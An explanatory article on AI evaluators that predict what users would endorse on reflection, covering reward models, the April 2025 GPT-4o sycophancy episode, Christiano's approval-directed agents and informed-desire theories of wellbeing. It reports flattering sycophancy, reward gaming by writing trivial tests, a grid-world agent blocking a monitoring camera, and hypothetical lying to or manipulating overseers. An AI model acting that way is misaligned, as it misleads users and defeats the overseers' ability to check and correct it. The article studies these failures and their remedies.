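# AI evaluators that predict what users would endorse on reflection

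## What the evaluator predicts and where it is used

An evaluator is a model that scores the answers or actions of an AI system. Developers use the scores to train chatbots, choose among candidate answers and check past ones. Most evaluators for chatbots learn from quick human ratings, such as a person choosing between two answers or pressing a thumbs-up button at the end of a conversation. An evaluator can instead predict the judgment a user would reach with more time, more information, or knowledge of what happened next.

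Suppose a user quarrels with a sibling about their mother's care and asks an assistant to draft an angry message. The draft is sharp and well written, and the user immediately approves and sends it. The next day there is no reply, and the user regrets the whole message. After a calm week and a long phone call, the user decides that the complaint was fair and had to be made, but that the two sentences about the sibling's marriage should have been left out.

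Of these verdicts, the first is the easiest to collect but the least informed. Later verdicts are not necessarily better targets for an evaluator. The regret of the second day may be as much a mood as the anger was. The verdict after a week draws on the sibling's response, which nobody could have known at the time of writing, and a message can turn out badly and still have been reasonable to send. "What the user would think later" is therefore too vague to predict. Whoever builds the evaluator has to specify what information the person has when they reconsider, how much time has passed, who they are with, and what state of mind they are in. These conditions make up a reflection procedure. The verdict a person reaches under them is a reflective judgment, and a favourable one is a reflective endorsement.

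The case has a second ambiguity. The user may regret the message and still think the assistant was right to write it when asked. An evaluator that learns from users' judgments of the text will therefore not reliably predict their judgments of the assistant's conduct, or vice versa.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is an evaluator that learns from comparisons, made by people or by another AI, and whose score then serves as a training signal. Builders prefer comparisons to marks out of ten because one rater's seven is another rater's five, while both can usually tell which of two answers they like better. The reward model itself is typically a language model with an altered last layer, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, r. A formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry connects those numbers to the choices people make:

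P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over many labelled pairs. The adjustment pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down when the model has the order wrong, and changes almost nothing when the winner already has a large lead.

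The formula uses only the differences between answers' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted probabilities, so the scale has no natural zero. The formula also ranks all answers on a single scale, so it cannot represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the score to change the assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) contains a plain description of the loop from the company that makes ChatGPT. The developer gives the language model a prompt, the model writes responses, one or more reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Many versions of the method also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximises the average of

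r(answer) − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

Here KL is a standard measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the size of the penalty for drift. People supply the comparisons at the start, and the score then replaces their judgments on far more answers than anyone could read.

Changing when the labels are collected can reverse which draft a reward model prefers. If 100 users in the position of the one above chose between the angry draft A and a cooler draft B, 80 might choose A in the first minute but only 30 after a calm week. A reward model fitted to the first set of labels would give A a lead of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. One fitted to the second set would give A a deficit of about 0.85, since ln(0.3/0.7) is about -0.85. The formula and training code are the same in both cases, but reinforcement learning would push the assistant towards A with the first model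 and B with the second. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't record when or how the person judged. High accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore no evidence that an evaluator has the right target, since a model can predict first-minute approval perfectly and be wrong about what users would choose a week later.

Mixing immediate and reflective labels does not help much if reflective labels are scarce. With nine immediate labels for every reflective one, the share choosing A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, and A still leads by about 1.10 in log-odds. Reflective labels cost more to collect, so a developer who does not reweight the data is likely to end up with a mixture like this.

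The labels also differ in a way the formula does not show. When an evaluator scores a draft before the user sends it, the sibling's reaction is not yet available as an input. If the evaluator learned from verdicts given a week later, it has to average over what could happen in that week. Suppose the sibling reacts badly in 60% of cases, and 90% of users in those cases would then rather have sent B. In the other 40%, the sibling reacts well, and 40% of users would rather have sent B. The right prediction is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70 in favour of B. This is a forecast of people's judgments, and it will be wrong for many individual users.

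### Four possible targets

Immediate approval is the rating a user gives at the end of an interaction, before its consequences are known. This rating is informative, because someone who dislikes an answer straight away often has a good reason. In the sibling case, however, it mostly shows that the draft matched the user's anger.

Later satisfaction is how content the user is at some later date, and a developer can observe it by asking again. Researchers have measured gaps between these ratings and immediate ones. Later satisfaction can also mislead. If the message caused the sibling to cancel a visit the user never knew about, the user may be satisfied a month later only because they don't know what happened. People also get used to bad outcomes. If a product team measures satisfaction by whether customers come back, it has an even less direct measure of whether the answer was good.

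An informed preference is what a person would prefer if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned without error. Philosophers disagree about which facts are relevant and whether the point of view that matters is the present self's or the better-informed self's. The more immediate problem for an evaluator is that nobody fully meets these conditions, so there are no informed preferences to collect as labels. A reflective judgment is a practical substitute, but it matches the informed preference only if the reflection procedure supplies the relevant facts and removes errors in reasoning, which a week of calm does not guarantee.

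Wellbeing is how well the user's life goes for them, and it can differ even from what an informed user prefers. A user may know that a message will start a quarrel that leaves them worse off, and still want to send it because it will get their mother better care. Some theories define wellbeing as the satisfaction of informed desires, perhaps only those about one's own life, and on those theories the difference shrinks or disappears. On any other theory, an evaluator that aims at wellbeing needs a standard that doesn't come from the user's own judgments, and someone has to choose that standard.

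### Training, ranking and audit

Training is the most consequential use of an evaluator, because an error in the score changes every later answer. Ranking is less consequential because it doesn't change the assistant. The assistant writes, say, four drafts, the evaluator scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The scores don't need a fixed zero point for this, since only their order matters.

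OpenAI has described a way to compare an evaluator's rankings with people's. Participants ranked four candidate responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI could then compare their reasoning with the explanations from its own "Model Spec Ranker". The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, and the Ranker, judging by its name, orders responses by how well they fit that document. That order may not match a given user's judgment, whether immediate or on reflection.

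In an audit, the evaluator reads past conversations and flags the ones a user would probably not endorse. If the evaluator learned only from comparisons between answers, its scores have no meaningful zero, so an auditor cannot tell from a score of 2.3 whether the user would regret the answer. The auditor needs either a reference answer to the same prompt for comparison or an evaluator trained on a question about a single answer, such as whether the user would want that answer again. Because an audit takes place after the conversation, there may also be evidence of how things turned out. If the user came back two days later to ask how to apologise, an evaluator with access to both conversations has much less to predict.

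### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of problems caused by optimizing for immediate approval in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It would have responded in much the same way to the user in the sibling case.

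The update included better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour more agreeable responses. OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

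In its own diagnosis, OpenAI wrote only that the changes "may have played a part", and it gave no figures that separate the effect of the thumbs signal from the effect of the other changes. The episode is good evidence that adding user ratings to a working mix of signals can help make a model sycophantic, but it does not prove that the ratings alone did so here.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, meaning tests on prepared datasets, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy to weigh against the positive results. It launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.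 The A/B test measured quick approval, so a model that had learned to win such approval would do well on it, and the test would miss much the same problems as the new training signal.

As a remedy, OpenAI announced that it would change how it collects and uses feedback in order to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This is a better target than a thumbs-up, but a user whom the model had talked into a flattering, false belief could stay satisfied for a long time.

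### What developers say they aim at

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published for its Claude models on 21 January 2026, separates a person's immediate desires from the final goals behind the request. It also asks Claude to respect the user's right to decide matters within their own life, and to give weight to long-term flourishing as well as immediate interests. It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable when it is of a kind the person "would endorse on reflection". For example, relying on Claude for a piece of code is fine if the user doesn't want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said that they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

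The passage gives no procedure for reflection, so Claude has to work from what the person has expressed, reasonable inference, and what people generally know about being a good presence in someone's life. Askell and colleagues limit this inference by saying that Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They add that people should leave their interactions with Claude feeling better off. This aim fits a little awkwardly with the reflective test, because flattering models are good at making people feel better at the end of a conversation.

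OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to reflective judgment. OpenAI writes there that a model which optimises for immediate approval fails in the cases its users did not anticipate, and that GPT should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. This is close to a reflection procedure, but it doesn't specify a length of time or a list of facts. OpenAI gives the example of a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email.

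Under the same passage, the model may raise the considerations and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. OpenAI argues that a model replaces the user's judgment with its own when it privately decides what the user "really" wants. Mowshowitz reads the position as a duty to warn people and then let them make their mistake.

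If an evaluator scores only the text of the message, by how the user would judge it after a calm week, training will favour an assistant that softens the draft without saying so or finds a reason not to write it. OpenAI's passage rules that out, as does Anthropic's guidance that Claude may voice a concern but should respect the user's wishes. An evaluator could avoid the problem by scoring the assistant's conduct over the whole exchange, because a user who regrets the message can still endorse that conduct. For example, the assistant might have asked whether the message could wait until morning, then written it when the user still wanted it.

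According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section in October 2025 that discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. As summarised in the notes, the rule is less conditional than Anthropic's and doesn't mention what the user would endorse. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI cites its commitment to optimise responses for user benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

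None of these aims is evidence that a deployed evaluator learned from reflective judgments. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and tries to keep exact training recipes out of it. On the day of the October update, the company acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the new text and that it was exploring new training methods, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The passages from Anthropic's constitution likewise describe conduct and do not specify which labels any reward model learned from. The closest thing to an inventory is OpenAI's 2025 list of considerations for choosing its reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The list does not include users' judgments after reflection, but it is not exhaustive,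 since it ends with "and so on".

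## Approval-directed agents: choosing the action a person would rate highest after reflection

In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI system could choose all its actions by predicting a person's reflective judgment. His essay *Approval directed agents* describes an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give "if he considered it at length", though Hugh usually does not consider it at all. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An agent that follows this rule is approval-directed. The estimate serves as an evaluator, and the agent uses its scores directly to choose actions.

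In a follow-up, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano writes the rule as choosing the action a that maximises V(a), where V(a) is the extent to which the human operator would, upon reflection, consider a a good action. Arthur can't look V(a) up, so in practice it maximises a prediction:

chosen action = argmax over a of E[V(a) | what Arthur knows]

E is the average of the ratings Arthur thinks Hugh might give, and argmax picks the action with the highest average. Christiano accepts that the formula is incomplete until someone defines "the operator" and "upon reflection".

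### One decision, step by step

Arthur starts with a list of possible actions. In the simplest version, a question-answering system estimates how Hugh would rate each action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating. Now and then the developer asks the real Hugh to spend a few hours evaluating an action, and adds his rating to the system's training data.

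Suppose Arthur takes 10,000 actions a day and the developer picks one in a thousand at random for a three-hour review. The ten reviews take 30 hours, while reviewing every action would take 30,000. Because most of the ratings are hypothetical, they can also be defined as the ratings Hugh would give if he had powerful computers, many assistants or far more time than any real decision would justify. Hugh can even rate very small decisions. Christiano suggests that in chess, Hugh might rate the program's choices about which lines to explore, and the resulting system could play much better than Hugh does.

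In the sibling case, the assistant has three options. It estimates a 60% chance that the user, after a few hours' thought, would call the two sentences about the sibling's marriage a mistake. The ratings below are invented and apply to the assistant's conduct, not to the message.

| Action | Immediate rating | Considered rating if the sentences were a mistake (60%) | Considered rating if they belonged (40%) | Expected considered rating |
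|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the message as asked | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Write it and point out the two sentences | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| Write nothing and advise waiting until morning | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |

An assistant that went by immediate ratings would write the message as asked. The approval-directed assistant writes it and also points out the two sentences. Writing the message as asked ranks first by immediate ratings but last by the ratings expected after reflection. That choice would still have been best in the 40% case, so the approval-directed assistant will sometimes annoy a user who was right.

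The result also depends on how Hugh uses the scale. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, while Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Hugh can prevent this by giving ratings that reflect how bad each result would be. If he gives a collapse 0, a safe crossing 1 and waiting 0.995, then waiting has a higher expected rating than crossing, 0.995 to 0.99. Alternatively, he can rate the action as it looked beforehand. A developer who asks raters only which action turned out best is collecting the same kind of all-or-nothing ratings that led Arthur to cross.

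### How this differs from pursuing an outcome

A goal-directed agent, in Christiano's contrast, has a utility function U that gives every outcome a number, and it chooses

argmax over a of E[U(outcome) | a]

Suppose U measures how well the siblings get along a year from now. An agent maximising U would also consider actions outside the table, such as telling the user that the message had gone out when it hadn't, or writing to the sibling without the user's knowledge. If it forecast that one of these would work best, it would do it, unless the designer had built honesty into U. The approval-directed assistant gets a rating for the lie itself, and most users would, on reflection, rate the lie near zero even if they liked the result.

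Judging outcomes also takes much more reflection than judging actions. Christiano argues that people might have to become radically wiser and settle every open question about their values to say how good a whole future is. To judge an action well enough to guide an AI system, they need to know only what the system knows. He imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given at least as much evidence and thinking time as the AI has. So a few hours of reflection might be enough for V, while U could require something close to omniscience.

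The drawback is that Arthur takes only actions that look good to both Arthur and Hugh. For example, a chess program that picks the moves Hugh would approve of, but doesn't rate each step of its search, will pass over a brilliant move that Hugh would mistake for a blunder.

The two rules can also choose the same action. If Hugh rates actions only by how good he expects their consequences to be, V(a) is the expected value of U according to Hugh. The agents then differ only where Hugh's forecasts differ from the machine's, and if he is as well informed as Arthur, they choose the same action. Christiano admits in *Act based agents*, a later Arbital post about this family of designs, that it is "not entirely clear what the key difference is" between them and traditional rational agents. IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents*, a wiki page of collected objections, includes the complaint that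 an approval-maximiser still takes the highest-scoring action. The case for approval-direction therefore depends on what the score measures. Much of that case comes from Hugh caring how a result comes about, and from the limits of what he can foresee.

### Leaving the goal open

A goal-directed agent with the wrong goal may never correct it, because it would judge the change by its current goal and count it as a loss. Christiano claims that an approval-directed agent avoids this lock-in. In an unforeseen situation, it does what the overseer would most approve of. It can revise its own reasoning, and even replace its overseer, if the current overseer would approve. The designer also doesn't have to decide in advance how the agent should treat tiny probabilities or infinite values, since the overseer would reject a choice with a plainly repugnant result.

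The same reasoning applies to an order to shut down. If the user would rate shutting down higher than staying on, the agent shuts down, even if it believes it could serve its users better by staying on.

This claim holds up fairly well, though the design does fix whose reflection counts at the start. Every later correction depends on that person's judgment. If Hugh has a prejudice that survives several hours of thought, the agent will act on it and will have no reason to replace him. Christiano acknowledges that these systems inherit their stability, or instability, from their overseers.

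### Deceiving the overseer

An agent that maximises its total future approval has a reason to spend several weeks persuading a user that it is always right, because this could raise its later ratings. Abram Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, calls the general difficulty the hard problem of wireheading, in which an agent manipulates the human judgment behind its reward. In the easy problem, the agent tampers with the system that supplies the reward. In theory, an approval-directed agent avoids the hard problem because it seeks approval for each action rather than planning to maximise approval overall. It judges the attempt at persuasion by what the user would think of it before being persuaded.

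There is now some experimental evidence. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, turned a version of Christiano's idea into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for its own reward plus the rewards that follow later, so an early action can earn credit for corrupting a later evaluation. MONA gives credit only for

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

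where s is the situation, r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only as far as the overseer can see why an action helps.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every answer was the same, and then wrote code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but did poorly on held-out tests. With MONA and the same rewards at each step, the model earned a lower measured reward but did better on the held-out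 tests, across ten training runs per method.

Farquhar and colleagues also built a small grid world in which an agent pushes blocks into a hole that a camera watches. The agent earns 1 for each block, minus 0.01 for every step, and the episode should end when the camera sees the first block go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera's view and push both blocks in, but the MONA agent did not. These settings are simple, and the programming experiment needed a slightly odd set-up in which the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

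MONA protects only against schemes that need more than one step. The agent has no incentive to set up its later rewards, but it can still gain by influencing the approval of its present action, for example by making a human rater think the action will turn out well. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that their method cannot fix a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear, since one flattering reply is enough to win the rating. In a case like the GPT-4o update, protection depends entirely on the quality of the rating, meaning whether a flattered user would see through the flattery on reflection.

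Christiano also concedes that if the developer collects real ratings for training, Hugh has to read descriptions of proposed actions, and a capable system may come up with one that distorts his judgment. He notes that some safety researchers consider this fatal to the approach.

Hindsight also causes problems. Christiano lists it among the resources a hypothetical Hugh might use. But when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results a frozen model got when it finished the task, multi-step cheating returned, because the agent in training learned to steer the frozen model. They want the overseer to approve a plan based on whether it seems good, and never on how it turned out.

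### Errors that cost performance

Christiano's other main claim is that an approval-directed agent fails gracefully. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, the agent would do careless work and someone would soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function, by contrast, has a reason to hide the problem from people who would fix it. *Act based agents* argues that a very wide range of behaviours around the right one is good enough. An agent with even a crude model of people can predict that they would disapprove of being killed or manipulated and would like it to ask when it is unsure, and it can learn the rest from there.

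In a small test of this in the grid world, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval signal, as though the overseer had poor foresight. The short-sighted agent became less reliable at the intended task and needed a longer planning horizon to perform well again, which is roughly the failure Christiano predicted. Random noise is an easy case, though. A real overseer's errors are more likely to lean in one direction, as they do when people overrate answers that agree with them, and an agent that searches enough actions will tend to find the ones the overseer misjudges. The crater argument is convincing for an agent that picks among a few ordinary options, but much less so for one that searches millions of strange ones.

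Even without disaster, the loss of performance can be large. Farquhar and colleagues mention "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which top players first took for a blunder. MONA would struggle to produce such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems. They expect that, for now, developers can detect and patch cheating in those systems.

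### Goals inside the predictor

Predicting what a person would think after several hours is hard, and a system that does it well may have to plan. For example, it might run a calculation or look up a fact because that would improve its prediction. The approval-directed agent would then contain a goal-directed reasoner whose goal is accurate prediction, and that reasoner might prefer the person to be easier to predict.

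Christiano replies that the internal decisions can be approval-directed too. Arthur would look up the fact because Hugh would approve of looking it up. In the sibling case, the user would probably approve of the assistant rereading messages they had shared with it and disapprove of it searching the sibling's private email, even if the email made the prediction more accurate. *Abstract approval-direction* gives each internal decision i its own function V_i, which ranks the options for that step. Hugh may give a bad action a high rating because he misunderstands it, and an agent that only maximises the final rating might find that action and take it. Christiano argues that if Hugh's approval also governs the reasoning, the agent won't look for such mistakes, because Hugh wouldn't approve of the search.

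One objection is that Hugh can also misjudge internal steps, which he probably understands less well than finished actions. Working out whether he would approve of a calculation is also itself a calculation, which creates a regress that Christiano accepts has to stop somewhere. At the lowest level, any program, including a goal-directed one, moves data around because that is the next instruction. What matters is that the developer, or the learning process, chose the low-level routines because they lead to behaviour Hugh approves of.

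The harder problem is that developers don't choose a neural network's internal steps. They reward the output, and training finds some internal process that produces it. In 2014 Christiano thought this search might well fail to produce an approval-directed agent, because a system that maximises reported approval in tests might not do so elsewhere. He later withdrew that conclusion and made this case a research priority. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes reinforcement learning's incentive for multi-step cheating, so a model might still cheat because of something it learned elsewhere. Christiano called internal goals probably the most important question to follow up, and neither his argument nor the MONA experiments settle it.

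### Amplification in place of long reflection

The few hours of reflection in Christiano's question are enough to rate many actions but not all, and training on real ratings rules out purely hypothetical resources. Christiano therefore uses amplification, in which a person helped by copies of the current AI system stands in for a person who reflects at length.

Suppose the assistant proposes a plan for moving the mother into a care home, and Hugh has to rate it. He asks one copy of the assistant to check the home's contract, another to summarise the medical notes, and a third to look for the best argument against the plan. After an afternoon, he reaches a rating that might have taken him weeks alone. The developer then trains a new version of the assistant to quickly predict ratings like this one. Copies of the new version help Hugh rate harder plans, and the cycle repeats. The training step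 is called distillation, and the whole cycle is called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA).

The person rating the actions doesn't need to be as clever as the assistant for an approval-directed agent to work. In *Act based agents*, Christiano asks only that users be "within striking distance" of their systems. It's fine if a person needs days to evaluate a decision that the machine makes in seconds.

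Reflecting for an afternoon with help from copies is still different from reflecting for a calm week. Copies can supply facts and arguments, but they can't make a person less angry. Amplification is therefore better suited to correcting errors caused by ignorance or bad reasoning than errors caused by mood. A copy may also misread the contract. If Hugh doesn't notice, his rating will train the next version to make the same mistake, and that version will help him with later ratings. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar risk for any overseer who delegates the prediction to a more powerful forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market. The forecaster may correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the agent would earn it by cheating.

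Christiano calls it a "big open question" whether reflection that people can actually carry out, such as a week of work with AI assistants, would leave them well enough informed. Eliezer Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic. In a 2018 critique on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, he objected that answers to one difficulty seemed to make others worse, and that he could see no concrete set-up in which the whole scheme worked at once. When Christiano and Amodei presented amplification for OpenAI, they said they had explored it and related methods only "in a preliminary way".

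With or without amplification, Arthur has to learn what "considered at length" means, because the phrase doesn't specify a procedure for reflection. Critics have argued that this leaves approval-direction no more robust than its rivals, since it still needs a model of the person as they are and a model of how thinking would change them. Christiano accepts that this is a problem but replies that it is more extreme for a utility function defined by reflection. He would rather define the procedure through examples, in which people carry out a particular kind of review and the predictor learns what they say at the end of it. "At length" then means whatever the developer had those people do. This makes the target concrete, but the developer has to choose the kind of review, and that choice is largely ethical even though it looks technical.

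### The 2026 reassessment

In March 2026 a post titled *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* tried to separate Christiano's idea from amplification. Its author has never believed that IDA's algorithms would work very well, but thinks there may be some merit in the idea of an agent that does only what its supervisors would want. The post starts from two difficulties Demski raised in 2018: how to trust a learned model of human evaluation, and how to make such an agent competitive with agents that plan ahead.

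The author argues that no human could inspect all the plans of a capable AI system, since even a person on an ordinary day considers several plans a second, or millions a year. A learned model of the person would have to inspect them instead, and its judgments may differ from the person's. The model may also limit what the system can do. An AI working on futuristic nanotechnology would form plans using concepts its supervisor has never heard of, and an accurate model of the supervisor could not evaluate them. One commenter suggests rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated supervisor can follow, since even an exotic concept presumably developed from simpler ones.

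The post adds an analogy with pride. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and has come to take pride in being honest. Alex would love Hugh's praise but wouldn't want to get it by tricking him. The trick would work on the real Hugh later, but when Alex considers it, the Hugh in Alex's imagination is appalled, so Alex drops the plan. In this analogy, the imagined Hugh plays the role of V in Christiano's rule. The post attributes such pride to an innate drive called "Approval Reward" and concludes that approval-direction is clearly compatible with powerful general intelligence, because people already have a form of it.

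The analogy only makes it plausible that a capable mind can care about approval without trying to manipulate the person who gives it. It doesn't explain how to train such a motive into a machine, and the author acknowledges that the post contains no plan for doing so. The motive isn't dependable in people either. In a footnote, the author concedes that Alex might still trick Hugh if other considerations outweighed his pride.

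Another commenter asks what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is actually good. Alex's picture of Hugh may have been wrong from the start, and a person can keep trying to please a parent who died years ago and would by now have changed their mind. Christiano's design partly addresses this with occasional real ratings from Hugh, which correct the predictor, but only for the kinds of action that Hugh has the time and knowledge to review.

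## Which reflection counts: informed-desire theories of wellbeing

Christiano's V(a) doesn't specify what counts as reflection, and philosophers of wellbeing have an older version of this problem. Many hold that what is good for a person is what that person would want under better conditions, but they disagree about what those conditions are. Moving from a person's actual attitudes to the ones they would have under such conditions is called idealisation.

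Most of these philosophers are subjectivists, who think that something is good for you because you have the right kind of desire for it. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) points out that this is a stronger claim than saying that people's desires match what is good for them. Desires could match what is good for people without making it good, just as a smoke alarm goes off when there is a fire but doesn't start the fire.

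### From actual desires to informed ones

A thirsty person wants to drink a glass of clear liquid, not knowing that it contains poison. A theory on which getting what she wants is always good for her implies that drinking it would be good for her. The obvious fix is to count the desires she would have if she knew the facts, since she would then no longer want to drink it.

This case shows little, however, because her only mistake is about means. There is nothing wrong with her desire to quench her thirst, and she learns from the facts only that this glass is a bad way to satisfy it. The philosopher Bernard Williams used a similar case of someone who mistakes petrol for gin. A theory could deal with both cases by counting only what people actually want for its own sake. Donald Hubin defends a view like this, according to Sobel. If someone is disappointed by what she thought she wanted, Hubin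 takes the disappointment as a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake.

Sobel adds two cases in which more seems to be wrong. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but the two are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. Someone else has no desire to eat pineapple but would love it if they tried it. There is no desire to correct in the second case, so a theory that counts only present desires for particular things misses a benefit. Hubin could reply that this person already wants to enjoy their food, and that pineapple is a means to that.

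Informed desires can account for cases that Hubin's view can't, where information changes what a person wants for its own sake. For example, someone might care passionately about a political cause, then stop caring when she learns that her passion comes from a wish to impress a friend. She has given up the goal itself rather than found a better way to pursue it.

### Brandt's test and Railton's adviser

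Richard Brandt proposed the best-known test in his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*. A desire is rational if it would survive a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Velleman (1988) describes it in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the information that would have a specific effect on their desires, drawing on the accepted science of their day, publicly available evidence and logic. Nobody tells them what to value at any stage. Brandt then defines "good" as what it would be rational to desire in this sense.

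The repetition matters because people can know a fact without it affecting what they want. A smoker may know the death rates and still want the next cigarette just as much. Brandt asks whether the desire would weaken if the smoker pictured the illness clearly, many times, and at moments when doing so could have an effect.

Limiting the test to the science of the day makes it more practical, but a smoker in 1920 could have completed it without learning that cigarettes cause lung cancer, which scientists had not yet established. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, objects that such a limit makes a person's good depend, implausibly, on when they live. But if Brandt drops the limit, nobody can carry out the test.

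Peter Railton proposed a different version in 1986. As *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) summarizes it, x is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want x. The informed self acts as an adviser to the actual one. *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Murphy, 1999) compares Railton's account with Sidgwick's and Brandt's and notes that only Railton's uses desires about desires.

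In the quarrel over the mother's care, suppose that vivid exposure to the facts, such as the sibling's night shifts and the price of the care home, would leave the user calm and wanting to ring the sibling at once. By Brandt's test, wanting to call is then rational. But the actual user hasn't had that exposure, and is so furious that they would be shouting within a minute. An adviser who knows all the facts would know this, and would want the user not to call tonight.

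Brandt's test gives the wrong answer here because the exposure changes the person whose situation is being judged. Philosophers call this kind of error the conditional fallacy. A defender of Brandt could describe the option more fully and ask whether the informed user would want to ring *while furious*. That gives the right answer, but only because the informed user is now judging what someone in a different state should do, as in Railton's theory.

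Railton's version needs a refinement too. Shemmer argues that my informed self cannot want me to want something that it would be irrational for me to want, and that we have to specify a rational way for me to acquire the desire. So what an adviser can reasonably want for me depends on what she could reliably tell me. Suppose a thirsty person has two identical glasses in front of her and the adviser knows that the left one is safe. Although it seems that the adviser should want her to want the left glass, the thirsty person has no reason to trust it over the right one if no message can get through, and the adviser should presumably want her to leave both alone. An AI assistant can at least tell the user what it knows, though the user may not believe it.

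### Whether one mind can compare many lives

Full information has to include what it would be like to live through an option, because people often get this wrong. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that no single mind could have this information about all the lives open to a person, and concludes that the approach is "unworkable". By 2009 he was calling informed desire the most plausible account available, although he still considered the objection serious.

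Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs the 1994 argument as a series of alternatives. If the informed self hasn't lived a given life, it may lack information that only experience provides. It could live all the lives one after another, but the earlier ones would affect how it experienced the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has already had a thousand possible first kisses can't find out what the next would be like for a person who had never kissed anyone.

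The informed self could instead forget each life before starting the next. Every kiss would then be a first kiss, but the process would produce many judges who each know one life from the inside, and their verdicts may conflict. Suppose one has lived as a nun, one as a soldier and one as a musician, and they rank the three lives like this:

- the nun: nun, soldier, musician
- the soldier: soldier, musician, nun
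- the musician: musician, nun, soldier

Two of the three prefer the nun's life to the soldier's, two prefer the soldier's to the musician's, and two prefer the musician's to the nun's, so majority voting doesn't identify a best life. Giving 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second doesn't help, because each life ends up with 3 points. Everyone involved has accurate information about the life they lived, so more facts about those lives won't break the tie.

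Several philosophers have replied that Sobel demands too much precision. According to Gwern, Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs, with a points system for ties and cycles, and argues that the ranking only has to be roughly accurate. People accept rough comparisons even between flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa denies that a judge must take up the viewpoint of a life to assess it, since knowledge *about* the life could be enough. Gwern rejects the requirement that the informed judge never make a mistake, arguing that almost any moral theory would fail it. A commenter adds that if equally well-informed selves disagree about two lives, perhaps neither life is better.

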